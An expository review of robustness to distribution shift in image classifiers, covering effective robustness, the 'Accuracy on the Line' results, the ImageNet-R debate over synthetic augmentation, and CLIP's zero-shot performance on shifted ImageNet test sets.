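Suppose the trend is logit(shifted accuracy) = logit(standard accuracy) − 0.6. For a model with 80% standard accuracy, the logit is 1.386. Subtracting 0.6 gives 0.786, which corresponds to a predicted shifted accuracy of 68.7%. If the model actually scores 72%, its ρ is 3.3 points. The table applies the same invented trend to several possible changes to a model that starts on the trend line.

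| Change to the model | Standard (%) | Shifted (%) | Trend predicts (%) | ρ | τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.0 | 68.7 | 68.7 | 0 | 0 |
| More robust, equally accurate | 80.0 | 72.0 | 68.7 | +3.3 | +3.3 |
| More accurate only | 85.0 | 75.7 | 75.7 | 0 | +7.0 |
| More robust, less accurate | 70.0 | 60.0 | 56.2 | +3.8 | −8.7 |
| Guesses at random on half the pictures | 40.0 | 34.4 | 26.8 | +7.6 | −34.3 |

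Neither measure is enough alone. The model that became more accurate has a τ of 7 points although it sits exactly on the trend. The model that guesses half the time has the highest ρ in the table but is useless. Its ρ is high because mixing in random guesses lowers both accuracies in proportion, while the trend predicts a steeper fall in shifted accuracy. This example is adapted from an observation in *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021). Taori and colleagues therefore require a useful intervention to have positive ρ and τ, and they found no model with large values of both.

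### Results for 204 models

Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions, producing about a billion predictions. Besides standard models, they tested 86 with a robustness intervention and 30 trained on much more data. The natural distribution shifts included ImageNetV2, ObjectNet (objects in varied scenes, with 113 classes that overlap ImageNet's), and video frames from ImageNet-Vid-Robust and YTBB-Robust. On ImageNet-A, the trend relating accuracy on the standard ImageNet test to accuracy on the shifted images bends at ResNet-50's accuracy, so they had to fit it with two line segments.

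Standard accuracy predicted shifted accuracy well on all four other datasets. The share of variance that the line explains, r², was 1.00 on ImageNetV2, 0.95 on both ObjectNet and the ImageNet-Vid-Robust frames, and 0.83 on the YTBB-Robust frames, whose categories match ImageNet's poorly.

The next table shows versions of ResNet-50 (the ImageNet-21K version differs slightly in design). The corruption column gives the average accuracy over 38 corruption types, including those in ImageNet-C.

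| Training of ResNet-50 | Standard accuracy (%) | Accuracy under corruption (%) | ρ on ImageNetV2 (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.1 | 41.6 | −0.77 |
| Stylized and ordinary pictures | 74.6 | 47.9 | 0.55 |
| AugMix | 77.5 | 50.8 | −0.53 |
| DeepAugment | 76.7 | 53.9 | 0.73 |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 75.8 | 58.3 | −0.08 |
| CutMix | 78.6 | 44.7 | −1.10 |
| Adversarial training (limit 4/255) | 62.4 | 32.4 | 0.53 |
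| Pretraining on ImageNet-21K | 80.4 | 52.2 | −0.63 |
| Training on Instagram pictures as well | 81.2 | 54.0 | 1.35 |

DeepAugment and AugMix together raised a network's accuracy under corruption by almost 17 points, but its accuracy on ImageNetV2 remained about what its ImageNet accuracy predicted. On ImageNet-C's corruptions, the network had an effective robustness (ρ) of 14.2 points, compared with 13.3 for a network trained directly on four of those corruptions. The augmentations therefore produce effective robustness to corruption, but it does not carry over to new photographs.

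Larger networks also stay close to the line. ResNet-18, ResNet-50 and ResNet-152 have ρ values of 0.46, −0.77 and 0.27 on ImageNetV2, while their standard accuracy rises from 69.8% to 78.3%. Larger networks are more accurate under this shift, but only by about as much as their higher standard accuracy predicts.

Among the accurate models, those clearly above the trend had trained on far more data. A ResNet-152 trained on 11,000 ImageNet classes reached a ρ of 2.1 points. Several ResNeXt models trained on a billion Instagram images reached about 1.5, and the Noisy Student network, which used 300 million extra images, reached 1.1. But a ResNet-101 also trained on 300 million images scored −0.23, and all five networks in one family pretrained on ImageNet-21K were below the line, by up to 1.35 points. The amount of data alone evidently doesn't determine ρ. Taori and colleagues suggest that the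 diversity or quality of the labels may play a role.

These gains are small even compared with the scatter among standard models. GoogLeNet, a standard network from 2014, lies 1.0 point above the line, and a wide ResNet-101 lies 0.9 points below it. A ρ of one point in a single model is therefore weak evidence that its training method helps. The Instagram result is more convincing because around ten related models, from ResNet-18 upward, all lie about one to two points above the line.

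### Corruption scores as predictors

ImageNet-C would be valuable even without direct transfer if a good score on it predicted robustness to natural shifts. Taori and colleagues tested this on models other than the standard ones. On ImageNetV2, the correlation between corruption robustness and ρ was 0.24, so corruption results account for about 6% of the variation in ρ. The correlation for robustness to adversarial attacks was −0.05. On ObjectNet, corruption robustness did not predict ρ (correlation −0.01).

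Part of the reason is that nearly all the models lie within two points of the line on ImageNetV2, so ρ has little variation for any score to predict. Corruption robustness was a better predictor on single video frames, with correlations of 0.61 for ImageNet-Vid-Robust and 0.52 for YTBB-Robust. This may be because video frames are often blurred and compressed.

Some individual corruptions predicted ρ on ImageNetV2 better than the average did. The correlation was 0.56 for brightness changes and 0.55 for colour saturation, both measured on the stored files. But a ResNet-50 trained on brightness changes had a ρ of −0.28, and one trained on saturation changes had a ρ of −0.27. Models that handle these corruptions well tend to be slightly more robust on new photographs, but training a network to handle them does not make it more robust on those photographs.

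Hendrycks and colleagues answered this case against synthetic tests with ImageNet-R, where augmentation did help.

### Adversarial training on video

Video also contains natural counterparts to the small changes that attackers make to images. Neighbouring frames look almost the same to people, yet a classifier may still recognise the object in one and miss it in the next. Taori and colleagues compared accuracy on a single frame, the anchor, with accuracy on a harder test that gives a model credit only if it correctly classifies every one of up to 20 similar frames around the anchor.

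Adversarially trained models were well above the trend, with an average ρ of 6.7 points on ImageNet-Vid-Robust and 4.9 on YTBB-Robust. They had learned to give the same prediction when an image changes slightly, and this carried over to non-adversarial changes.

But the adversarially trained models started from much lower accuracy. For the ResNet-50 versions, which can be compared directly with the original network, the average ρ on ImageNet-Vid-Robust was 4.3 points and the average τ was −8.5. Replacing an ordinary ResNet-50 with an adversarially trained one would therefore reduce the loss of accuracy between frames but increase the number of mistakes on the worst frames. On YTBB-Robust the average τ was only −0.7, and some models had a positive τ.

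A few simple augmentations gave positive ρ and τ on YTBB-Robust's anchor frames. Training on JPEG compression gave a ρ of 5.4 points and a τ of 6.3, and training on Gaussian noise gave 3.6 and 4.0. These gains did not appear consistently on the other natural shifts. The ρ values are also less certain than the τ values, because only ρ depends on a trend line, and the line used here has the loosest fit of the four.

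### More data from the same source

Since extra data was the only remedy that helped on several natural shifts, Taori and colleagues tested whether quantity alone could produce the effect. They trained networks on random subsets of ImageNet, ranging from half of the training images to one in 32 (about 40,000 images). Accuracy fell steadily as the subsets shrank, but ρ on ImageNetV2 stayed the same. They also trained networks on 500, 250 and 125 of the 1,000 classes, tested them all on the same 125, and again found that accuracy changed but ρ did not.

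A network trained on a random subset of ImageNet learns less than one trained on the whole, but from the same mix of scenes, styles and camera angles. Instagram adds kinds of picture that ImageNet lacks, so the experiment is consistent with the idea that variety matters more than volume. It doesn't establish this, because all the subsets were smaller than ImageNet. Taori and colleagues point out that extra data might begin to help only once accuracy on ordinary pictures is nearly saturated.

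### Accuracy on the line

To investigate how general the trend is, Miller and colleagues trained more than 3,000 models on several tasks and ran about 100,000 evaluations. They converted accuracies to the probit scale by applying the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, Φ⁻¹. This has nearly the same effect as using the logit scale.

| Training data | Shifted test | Share of variance explained (R²) |
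|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2, a repeat of the test set | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10, with pictures from ImageNet | 0.991 |
| CIFAR-10 | Simulated fog | 0.990 |
| ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images, 2002 to 2013 | Satellite images, 2016 to 2018 | 0.984 |

On CIFAR-10.2, nearest-neighbour classifiers, random forests and other older methods fell on the same line as deep networks. Changing a network's size, stopping its training early or training it on as little as 1% of the data moved it along the line. These results extend the subsampling result for ImageNet to other tasks and mean the line is not merely a by-product of which models researchers publish.

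The linear relationship between standard accuracy and accuracy under the shift, with its own slope and offset, is surprising because older theory only limits the gap between the two accuracies, depending on how different the two distributions are. Within that limit, models with equal standard accuracy could have very different accuracies under the shift.

Recht and colleagues had offered a simple model of how a line could arise. Suppose that each classifier has a single level of skill $s$ and each picture a difficulty, and that the chance of a correct answer depends only on the difference between them. If the difficulties in test set $k$ follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu_k$ and variance $\sigma_k^2$, then

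$$\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_k)=\frac{s-\mu_k}{\sqrt{\sigma_k^2+1}}.$$

Both accuracies are linear in $s$ on this scale, so they are linear in each other. In this model, every classifier has a ρ of zero. A classifier can deviate from the line only if it has an ability that matters more on one test set than on the other.

Miller and colleagues describe such an ability geometrically. Imagine two classes whose pictures form round clouds centred on the points $\mu$ and $-\mu$, with spread $\sigma$. A linear classifier with weights $\theta$ separates them. The shift shrinks or stretches the centres by a factor $\alpha$, moves them by a distance $\beta$ in a random direction $\Delta$ (this $\beta$ is a plain number, not the trend), and multiplies the spread by $\gamma$. Working out the accuracies gives

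$$\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{shifted}})=\frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{standard}})+\frac{\beta}{\gamma\sigma}\cdot\frac{\theta^{\top}\Delta}{\|\theta\|}.$$

Only the last term, which measures how closely a classifier's weights align with the direction of the shift, can separate two classifiers with the same standard accuracy. In a space with many dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any other. With 100,000 dimensions, the alignment $\theta^{\top}\Delta/\|\theta\|$ is typically about 0.003, so all the classifiers fall on practically the same line. For example, if $\alpha=0.7$ and $\gamma=1$, every classifier with 90% standard accuracy has about 81.5% accuracy under the shift.

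The argument requires the classifier's weights to be independent of the direction of the shift. An attacker who knows the classifier uses its weights to choose that direction, so adversarial accuracy does not follow the line. Pretraining data can also contain information about the shift, and a model that uses it can score above the line. This fits the result that some large datasets helped and others didn't, though the argument treats the data as two round clusters of points, which are much simpler than real photographs.

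### Exceptions to the line

Miller and colleagues also found shifts in which accuracy on familiar data did not reliably predict accuracy on new data. In Camelyon17, a classifier trained to find tumours in images of breast tissue is tested on images from a new hospital, which stains and scans its samples differently. Models with 95% accuracy on the familiar hospitals scored between about 50% (chance) and 95% at the new one. Averaging each model over ten training runs did not remove this variation. Strong data augmentation reduced it, but pretraining on ImageNet did not.

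Gaussian noise on CIFAR-10 is another exception, with an R² of only 0.44. A possible reason is that it violates the geometric model's assumption that a shift changes the spread of the data by the same factor in every direction. Photographs vary much more in some directions than in others, but Gaussian noise adds the same amount of variation in each, so its effect on a classifier depends on which directions the classifier relies on. When the researchers used noise with the same pattern of variation as CIFAR-10 images, R² rose to 0.93. This agrees with the Fourier account of corruption, in which noise mainly harms networks that depend on fine detail. It also helps explain why augmentation can produce a ρ of 14 points on ImageNet-C and none on ImageNetV2.

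Pretraining changed the trend on only some tasks. Networks pretrained on ImageNet before fine-tuning did better on satellite images but stayed on the same trend line as networks trained from scratch. On photographs from wildlife cameras at new locations, they followed a different line. Miller and colleagues conjecture that pretraining on ImageNet makes networks more robust to changes in viewpoint, which helps with a new camera position but not with satellite images, which are always taken from directly overhead. The wildlife trend for networks trained from scratch was loose, with an R² of 0.54, so effective robustness is less well defined there.

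Later researchers found that the relationship can reverse. Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, showed on several datasets that higher standard accuracy can come with lower accuracy under a shift. (ID and OOD stand for in-distribution and out-of-distribution.) In such cases, a researcher who picks models by standard accuracy will systematically miss the most robust ones. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, found that a reversal can occur when noisy data is combined with many nuisance features, which carry no real information about the class. For linear classifiers, they proved a lower bound on the error under such a shift.

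Shortcuts are a related cause of reversals, and an invented example shows what a reversal does to ρ. Suppose that a classifier can recognise cows by their shape, which works for 85% of both standard and shifted pictures, or by the grass behind them, which works for 95% of standard pictures but only 50% of shifted ones. If models use the grass on different shares of the pictures, their accuracies range from 85% on both sets to 95% on standard pictures and 50% on shifted ones. Each extra point of standard accuracy lowers accuracy under the shift by 3.5 points. A trend fitted to these models slopes downward and passes through all of them, so ρ is zero even for the model that uses only shape, which is the most robust.

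### When a trend line is a fair baseline

The results on ImageNetV2, where the line fits hundreds of models almost perfectly, still hold despite these exceptions, but researchers have to check the trend for each new shift before they subtract it. ρ is informative if the standard models lie close to a rising line and the model under test lies further from it than they do. On Camelyon17, where equally accurate models differ by up to 45 points on the shifted data, a fitted line would be a poor predictor of any single model's score.

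The line must also cover the accuracy range of the models being compared with it. The most accurate standard model that Taori and colleagues tested reached 84.7%, while the Noisy Student network reached 88.3%, so the network's ρ of 1.1 points depends on extending the line beyond the standard models. At low accuracies, where many adversarially trained models lie, part of a positive ρ may come from the same effect that gives random guessing a positive ρ.

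The same data must also count as standard for both the baseline models and the model under test. A network trained on a billion Instagram pictures has learned from other kinds of images than ImageNet's, so its ImageNet accuracy means something different. This became a serious problem once researchers compared ImageNet models with models trained on web images.

A high ρ on one shift is also weak evidence of a high ρ on others, as the video results show. Tests of whether models rely on shortcuts, such as recognizing a cow by the grass behind it, have the same weakness. In *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024) compared published results for 22 methods meant to stop models from using shortcuts. The best method on Waterbirds, where backgrounds mislead a bird classifier, was the second worst on another image test, NICO++. They measured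 accuracy on the group of images with the lowest accuracy, not ρ, so the disagreement does not come from subtracting a trend.

Whether to subtract the trend depends on the question. A researcher who claims that a training method adds robustness needs to subtract it, because otherwise any gain in ordinary accuracy would count as evidence. Someone choosing a classifier to use mainly needs to know how often it will be right on the images it will be given. The ResNet-152 trained on 11,000 classes has almost twice the ρ of the Noisy Student network on ImageNetV2, but the Noisy Student network classifies about 81% of those images correctly, which is higher than the ResNet-152's accuracy even on standard images.

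## ImageNet-R and the dispute over synthetic benchmarks, 2020 to 2021

Two days before Taori and colleagues posted their 2020 paper, Hendrycks and colleagues released *The Many Faces of Robustness*, which reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about data augmentation. Its main evidence is ImageNet-R, a set of unaltered pictures on which networks trained with DeepAugment and AugMix do much better than ordinary ones. An early version of Taori and colleagues' paper had been public since late 2019, and Hendrycks and colleagues set out to test its claims, among others.

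Besides the four remedies, they examined three general claims about robustness: that texture bias makes networks fragile, that accuracy on familiar data entirely determines accuracy under natural shifts, and that remedies based on synthetic changes do not help with natural ones. Basart, a co-author, attributes the last two claims to Taori's group.

### The four new test sets

Basart argues that older test sets could not settle these claims because natural shifts often change time, place, camera and other factors at once, in unknown ways. The new sets were meant to separate these factors.

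ImageNet-R contains 30,000 renditions of objects from 200 ImageNet classes. Hendrycks and colleagues looked for the kinds of paintings and drawings that ImageNet's makers had excluded, searching Flickr with terms such as "origami", "embroidery", "graffiti", "tattoos" and "plush objects". Workers on Mechanical Turk filtered the results, and graduate students checked them by hand. The team also added ImageNet-Sketch, an existing collection of line drawings, after removing mirrored duplicates, completely black pictures and a "pirate ship" class whose pictures were wrong.

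A rendition roughly keeps an object's shape but replaces its texture. An embroidered goldfish, for example, has thread instead of scales. ImageNet-R therefore tests texture bias without using software to alter the images. People have little trouble with such images, and psychologists found in 1988 that people recognise line drawings of scenes as quickly and accurately as photographs. Renditions don't perfectly separate shape from texture, though, because cartoons and plush toys also have odd proportions, and a sketch often has no background.

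Real Blurry Images is much smaller, with 1,000 Flickr photographs that the team found by adding the word "blurry" to ImageNet class names. It isolates real blur, which ImageNet-C only simulates.

In StreetView StoreFronts, a classifier sorts shop fronts, cropped from Google Street View pictures, into 20 types of business. Google took the 200,000 training pictures in the United States, Canada and Mexico in 2019 with a newer camera system. One test set of 10,000 pictures matches the training set. Four more of the same size each change one attribute: the country (France), the year (2017 or 2018) or the camera (an older system). As a reason to study such shifts, Basart cites a classifier for diabetic eye disease that was tuned in the laboratory and did worse in clinics in Thailand. The team could not release the Street View pictures, so outsiders cannot check these results.

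DeepFashion Remixed does something similar for clothes. Its 48,000 training pictures show garments of medium size, partly hidden, from the side or back and without zoom. Each of its eight test sets changes one of these four attributes. A picture may show several garments, so classifiers are scored out of 100 by mean average precision, which measures how well they rank pictures that contain a given type of garment above those that don't.

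### Results on renditions

The table gives the top-1 errors Basart reports on ImageNet-R and on ordinary ImageNet pictures of the same 200 classes. CBAM is a self-attention module.

| Network and training | ImageNet-R (%) | Ordinary pictures (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 63.9 | 7.9 | 56.0 |
| + ImageNet-21K pretraining | 62.8 | 7.0 | 55.8 |
| + CBAM | 63.2 | 7.0 | 56.2 |
| + adversarial training | 68.6 | 25.1 | 43.5 |
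| + speckle noise | 62.1 | 8.1 | 54.0 |
| + Stylized ImageNet | 58.5 | 8.9 | 49.6 |
| + AugMix | 58.9 | 7.1 | 51.8 |
| + DeepAugment | 57.8 | 7.5 | 50.3 |
| + DeepAugment and AugMix | 53.2 | 8.0 | 45.2 |
| ResNet-152 | 58.7 | 6.8 | 51.9 |

An ordinary ResNet-50 misclassifies about one in thirteen photographs and almost two in three renditions. DeepAugment, which distorts training pictures by passing them through damaged image-processing networks, lowered the error on renditions by 6.1 percentage points. Combined with AugMix, it lowered that error by 10.7 points, while the error on ordinary photographs hardly changed. Neither method was designed for embroidery or tattoos, so this is a case of synthetic changes helping on natural pictures.

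The gap in the last column is misleading. The adversarially trained network has the smallest gap because it lost more accuracy on photographs than on renditions, and it makes the most mistakes on both.

Hendrycks and colleagues read the results as support for the texture account, since the augmentations that helped most also distort textures. That evidence is circumstantial, because the errors alone don't show whether the augmented networks now classify images by shape. Some of the 5.4-point gain from Stylized ImageNet may also come from familiarity with artistic styles, since its pictures imitate artworks and ImageNet-R contains paintings.

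### Real blur, snow and fog

Every method that had helped on ImageNet-C also helped on Real Blurry Images, and the combination of DeepAugment and AugMix had the lowest error. Basart concludes that ImageNet-C can substitute for real-world corruption. The evidence for blur is encouraging, although chance alone shifts a score on 1,000 pictures by a point or two. Real Blurry Images doesn't cover noise, weather or compression.

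A later experiment supplied missing data for part of the weather group. In *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) studied segmentation models, which assign a class such as "road" or "pedestrian" to every pixel of a street scene. All the models had been trained on Cityscapes, a standard set of street photographs. The researchers tested them on Cityscapes photographs altered with the 15 ImageNet-C corruptions at medium severity, and on real photographs of similar streets at night and in fog, rain and snow.

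| Synthetic corruption | Real condition | Correlation of scores |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all 15 | All conditions | 0.759 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 |

Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that synthetic corruptions are a reliable proxy for real ones on average, but not always individually. Simulated snow predicts performance in real snow well, although it doesn't look much like it. Simulated fog predicts performance in real fog worse than simulated frost does, so a corruption's name doesn't reliably indicate what it measures. The weak result for night is less surprising, since ImageNet-C's brightness corruption makes pictures lighter.

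These are correlations between raw scores. A generally better model tends to score higher on both sets of pictures, which produces a correlation even if corruption robustness itself does not transfer. Taori's group subtracts the trend for this reason, so 0.759 is not directly comparable with their much lower correlations.

### French shop fronts and clothing

The augmentations failed on the other two sets. The table gives errors on StreetView StoreFronts.

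| Training of ResNet-50 | Matching test (%) | Older camera (%) | 2017 (%) | France (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 27.2 | 28.6 | 27.7 | 56.7 |
| Speckle noise | 28.5 | 29.5 | 29.2 | 57.4 |
| Style transfer | 29.9 | 31.3 | 30.2 | 59.3 |
| DeepAugment | 30.5 | 31.2 | 30.2 | 59.1 |
| AugMix | 26.6 | 28.0 | 26.5 | 55.4 |

Changing the camera or year barely affected error, but testing on French images roughly doubled it for every network, and the best augmentation recovered only 1.3 points. DeepAugment, the strongest single method on ImageNet-R, made the classifier less accurate on both American and French images. Basart suggests that augmentation mainly counters texture bias, or that existing methods are not varied enough to imitate a change in how buildings look.

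On clothing images, an ordinary ResNet-50 scored 77.6 on the familiar set and averaged 55.1 on the eight shifted sets, a gap of 22.5 points. The gap stayed between 22.1 and 23.4 points with every remedy Basart lists for this network, and with the larger ResNet-152. Several remedies raised the scores. Pretraining on ImageNet-21K, for example, added 3.2 points on both the familiar and the shifted sets.

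Scores were lowest on small garments (39.4) and heavily hidden ones (41.2). Random Erasure, an augmentation that deletes rectangles from the training pictures, directly imitates hidden garments, but it raised the score on heavily hidden ones by only 1.4 points. Style transfer, which hides nothing, raised it by 2.0.

ImageNet-21K pretraining made one large difference that is hidden in the averages, raising ResNet-50's score on garments that nobody is wearing from 50.5 to 63.0. The extra data may not be the only cause, because a ResNet-101 without this pretraining reached 60.7.

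### Which remedy helped on which shift

Basart gathers these results in a table, which he calls "a highly simplified account". A plus means there is evidence that the remedy helps, and a minus means there is either evidence against it or no evidence. The cells left empty are for remedies that have no rating on shop fronts.

| Remedy | ImageNet-C | Real Blurry Images | ImageNet-R | DeepFashion Remixed | StreetView StoreFronts |
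|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger models | + | + | + | − | |
| Self-attention | + | + | − | − | |
| Diverse data augmentation | + | + | + | − | − |
| Pretraining | + | + | − | − | |

No remedy has a plus in every column. The warning about simplification matters because the signs do not show the size of the effects or how they differed between methods in the same row. Gains of 10.7 and 5.2 points on ImageNet-R both count as a plus. Speckle noise is an augmentation, but it gained only 1.8 points on renditions, and the plus for augmentation is based on the more varied methods. This version also omits ImageNet-A, where the pattern was almost reversed, with pretraining helping and most augmentation doing little.

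The mixed results led Hendrycks and colleagues to suspect that robustness is "multivariate", the idea behind their title. By this they mean that no single property of a model determines how well it handles every natural shift. If so, a score on ImageNetV2 or ImageNet-C alone is weak evidence of how a model will handle other shifts, and they recommend testing ImageNet models on at least ImageNet-C and ImageNet-R.

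### A billion Instagram pictures

The most debatable entry in the table is the minus for pretraining under ImageNet-R. It rests on pretraining with ImageNet-21K, which lowered the error by only 1.1 points. But Hendrycks and colleagues also tested a ResNeXt-101 that was pretrained to predict the hashtags of about a billion Instagram pictures and then trained on ImageNet. Its error on renditions was 24.2%, against 57.5% for the same network without the Instagram pretraining, by far the largest improvement in the study.

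"The Many Faces of Robustness" set aside the result from pretraining on Instagram images because Instagram contains renditions and ImageNet excludes them. A network trained on thousands of cartoon dogs is not generalising to an unfamiliar style when it recognises another. The paper concluded that pretraining on data comparable to ImageNet was ineffective.

Discounting the Instagram result because the training data includes the kind of picture in the test is reasonable as a statement about generalisation, but too harsh as a verdict on pretraining. The hypothesis was that pretraining on larger *and more diverse* datasets improves robustness. ImageNet-21K is larger, but it is part of the same ImageNet project, which collected only photographs. Instagram is the dataset that adds diversity, so excluding it leaves the hypothesis with little chance of success. The same strictness would also count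 against Stylized ImageNet, whose artwork styles the study accepts as evidence for augmentation. The ImageNet-21K result shows only that ten times more photographs of much the same kind barely help with drawings.

Basart writes that DeepAugment, combined with other augmentations, can outperform a model pretrained on 1,000 times more labelled data. This is true on ImageNet-C, but on ImageNet-R the pretrained model, the Instagram network, does better by a clear margin.

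| Training of ResNeXt-101 | mCE on ImageNet-C (%) | Error on ImageNet-R (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet with DeepAugment and AugMix | 44.5 | 47.9 |
| Instagram, then ImageNet | 51.7 | 24.2 |

The augmented network makes twice as many mistakes on renditions as the Instagram network. Someone who needs a classifier for cartoons would therefore choose the Instagram network regardless of how it gained that ability, but a researcher studying how networks handle unfamiliar images would want to know how many renditions were in its training data. Taori and colleagues asked the network's makers about this but had no estimate when they published. Later models had much lower error rates. The leaderboard *Domain Adaptation on ImageNet-R* lists an error of 3.9% in March 2022 for a model that averages the weights of several fine-tuned networks.

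### The reanalysis by Taori and colleagues

ImageNet-R appeared too late for the first version of Taori and colleagues' paper. A NeurIPS reviewer cited it as a natural shift on which some interventions do have an effect, and asked for a more careful account of what "natural distribution shift" covers. Taori and colleagues then added ImageNet-R and the DeepAugment models to their collection, and the reviewer thanked them for doing so "even though it doesn't make the story easier".

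Measurements of effective robustness (ρ), the accuracy beyond what the trend among standard models predicts, confirmed that DeepAugment with AugMix helps on ImageNet-R. There, ρ was 11.2 points for ResNeXt-101 and 10.2 for ResNet-50, whereas the same combination had shown practically no effective robustness on ImageNetV2. Other models did even better on ImageNet-R.

| Model | ρ on ImageNet-R (points) |
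|---|---|
| Best model with extra training data | 29.1 |
| Adversarially trained network with feature denoising | 22.7 |
| ResNeXt-101 with DeepAugment and AugMix | 11.2 |
| ResNet-50 with DeepAugment and AugMix | 10.2 |
| EfficientNet with AdvProp | 7.5 |

The leading group consists of the Noisy Student network and networks trained on Instagram. Extra data did not always help here either. Several ResNets trained on ImageNet-21K, or on a collection of 100 million Flickr pictures, had a ρ near zero or below. The Flickr result is hard to explain with a simple account of how data affects robustness, because most of ImageNet-R comes from Flickr and the 100 million pictures very probably include some renditions.

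The second row of the table seems to contradict Hendrycks and colleagues, whose adversarially trained ResNet-50 did worse on renditions than the ordinary one. The results probably differ because the networks do. The adversarially trained ResNet-50 classified only about 54% of ordinary ImageNet pictures correctly. The networks Taori's group used reach 62% to 68%, and most of them contain extra layers that smooth out noise in the internal signals. The best one also had a positive relative robustness τ, scoring 5.7 points higher on renditions than its starting model. Adversarial training can therefore help with renditions if it doesn't lower ordinary accuracy too much, although nobody in this exchange explained why it helps.

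The ranking of AdvProp, the milder variant of adversarial training, depends on the measure. Among models trained without extra data, an AdvProp network had the highest accuracy on ImageNet-R, at 57.8%. It fell behind DeepAugment once the trend was subtracted, because its base model, an EfficientNet, was already more accurate.

### Where the two groups disagree

Much of the dispute is about wording. In July 2020 Taori and colleagues wrote of "little to no transfer" of robustness from synthetic to natural shifts. In September, with ImageNet-R in their collection, they changed this to "often little to no transfer". Hendrycks and colleagues were arguing against the claim that synthetic remedies do not help on natural shifts. A single clear counterexample refutes that claim, but not the weaker one that they often do not help. Hendrycks and colleagues' own results on images of shop fronts and clothes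 support the weaker claim.

Most of the remaining disagreement comes from the choice of test. Augmentation with DeepAugment and AugMix improves accuracy on renditions and blurry photographs, but does almost nothing for ImageNetV2, ObjectNet's household scenes, French storefronts or clothes. Whether synthetic training appears to work on natural shifts therefore depends on whether a researcher treats ImageNet-R or ImageNetV2 as the model case. Neither choice is obviously right, and the reviewer who had raised ImageNet-R also thought ImageNetV2 a poor leading example, because quirks in how it was collected explain much of the drop in accuracy on it. The reviewer would have put ObjectNet first.

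The groups also treat ordinary accuracy differently, as Hendrycks and colleagues compare errors and gaps without fitting a trend. This does not affect their best result, because the network with both augmentations is as accurate on photographs as the baseline. Its gain of 10.7 points on renditions is close to the ρ of 10.2 that Taori's group measured.

It makes a large difference for the smaller gains, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose the trend on the logit scale has a slope of 1 (an assumption for illustration, not a measured value) and passes through the ordinary ResNet-50, which correctly classifies 92.1% of photographs and 36.1% of renditions. The trend then predicts the following accuracies on renditions.

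| Network | Photographs (%) | Renditions, predicted (%) | Renditions, actual (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 93.2 | 39.9 | 41.3 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet-21K pretraining | 93.0 | 39.2 | 37.2 |
| ResNet-50, DeepAugment and AugMix | 92.0 | 35.8 | 46.8 |

On this assumption, ResNet-152's better ordinary accuracy predicts 3.8 of the 5.2 points it gained on renditions, and a steeper trend would predict even more. The plus for larger models in the remedy table therefore means that they make fewer mistakes on renditions, but it is weak evidence that size adds robustness in Taori's sense. ImageNet-21K pretraining falls below the prediction, which agrees with the negative ρ that Taori's group found for several such models.

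How well ImageNet-C scores predict results on renditions depends on which models one includes. Across all the non-standard models, Taori and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.35 between corruption robustness and ρ on ImageNet-R. The correlation was 0.76 among models that used a robustness intervention other than adversarial training and no extra data. Corruption scores are therefore fairly useful for comparing augmentations on renditions, but unreliable for comparing different kinds of remedy. The Instagram network, for example, has a middling mCE but very low error on drawings.

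For future work, Taori's group asked researchers to control for ordinary accuracy and to test every supposedly robust model on natural shifts. Basart agreed that one test is not enough, but argued that test sets for unfamiliar data already outnumbered published methods for handling it, and preferred that researchers develop new methods.

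## CLIP and the effect of pretraining on web images, 2021 to 2023

In 2021 OpenAI introduced CLIP, the first model with large effective robustness on ImageNetV2, ObjectNet and ImageNet-R at the same time. CLIP differed from earlier classifiers in its training data, training task and method of classifying images, so researchers could not tell from its scores alone which difference made it more robust. Experiments in 2022 suggested that it was the training images. In 2023 another group argued that much of the apparent robustness came from measuring every model against ImageNet.

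### How CLIP classifies pictures

Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained CLIP on 400 million pictures from the internet, each paired with the text that accompanied it. CLIP consists of two networks, an image encoder $g$ that turns a picture into a list of numbers and a text encoder $h$ that turns a caption into a list of the same length. Contrastive training makes each picture's list more similar to that of its own caption than to those of other captions. OpenAI's public announcement, *CLIP*, describes the task as finding a picture's caption among 32,768 randomly chosen ones. OpenAI had first tried to predict the text from the picture, but the contrastive task was 4 to 10 times more efficient for zero-shot classification on ImageNet.

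To classify a picture $x$, the user writes a caption $s_i$ for each class, such as "a photo of a goldfish", and CLIP predicts the class whose caption is most similar to the picture:

$$\hat y=\arg\max_i\,\langle g(x),h(s_i)\rangle.$$

The captions replace the final layer that an ordinary classifier learns from labelled examples. CLIP therefore needs none of ImageNet's 1.28 million labelled training pictures, and a user can change the classes by changing the captions. In practice, researchers average several wordings per class.

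### Comparison with ResNet-101

Radford and colleagues compared their best CLIP model, a vision transformer, with a ResNet-101 trained on ImageNet that has the same ImageNet accuracy.

| Test set | ResNet-101 (%) | Zero-shot CLIP (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.2 | 76.2 | 0 |
| ImageNetV2 | 64.3 | 70.1 | 5.8 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 25.2 | 60.2 | 35.0 |
| ObjectNet | 32.6 | 72.3 | 39.7 |
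| ImageNet-R | 37.7 | 88.9 | 51.2 |
| ImageNet-A | 2.7 | 77.1 | 74.4 |

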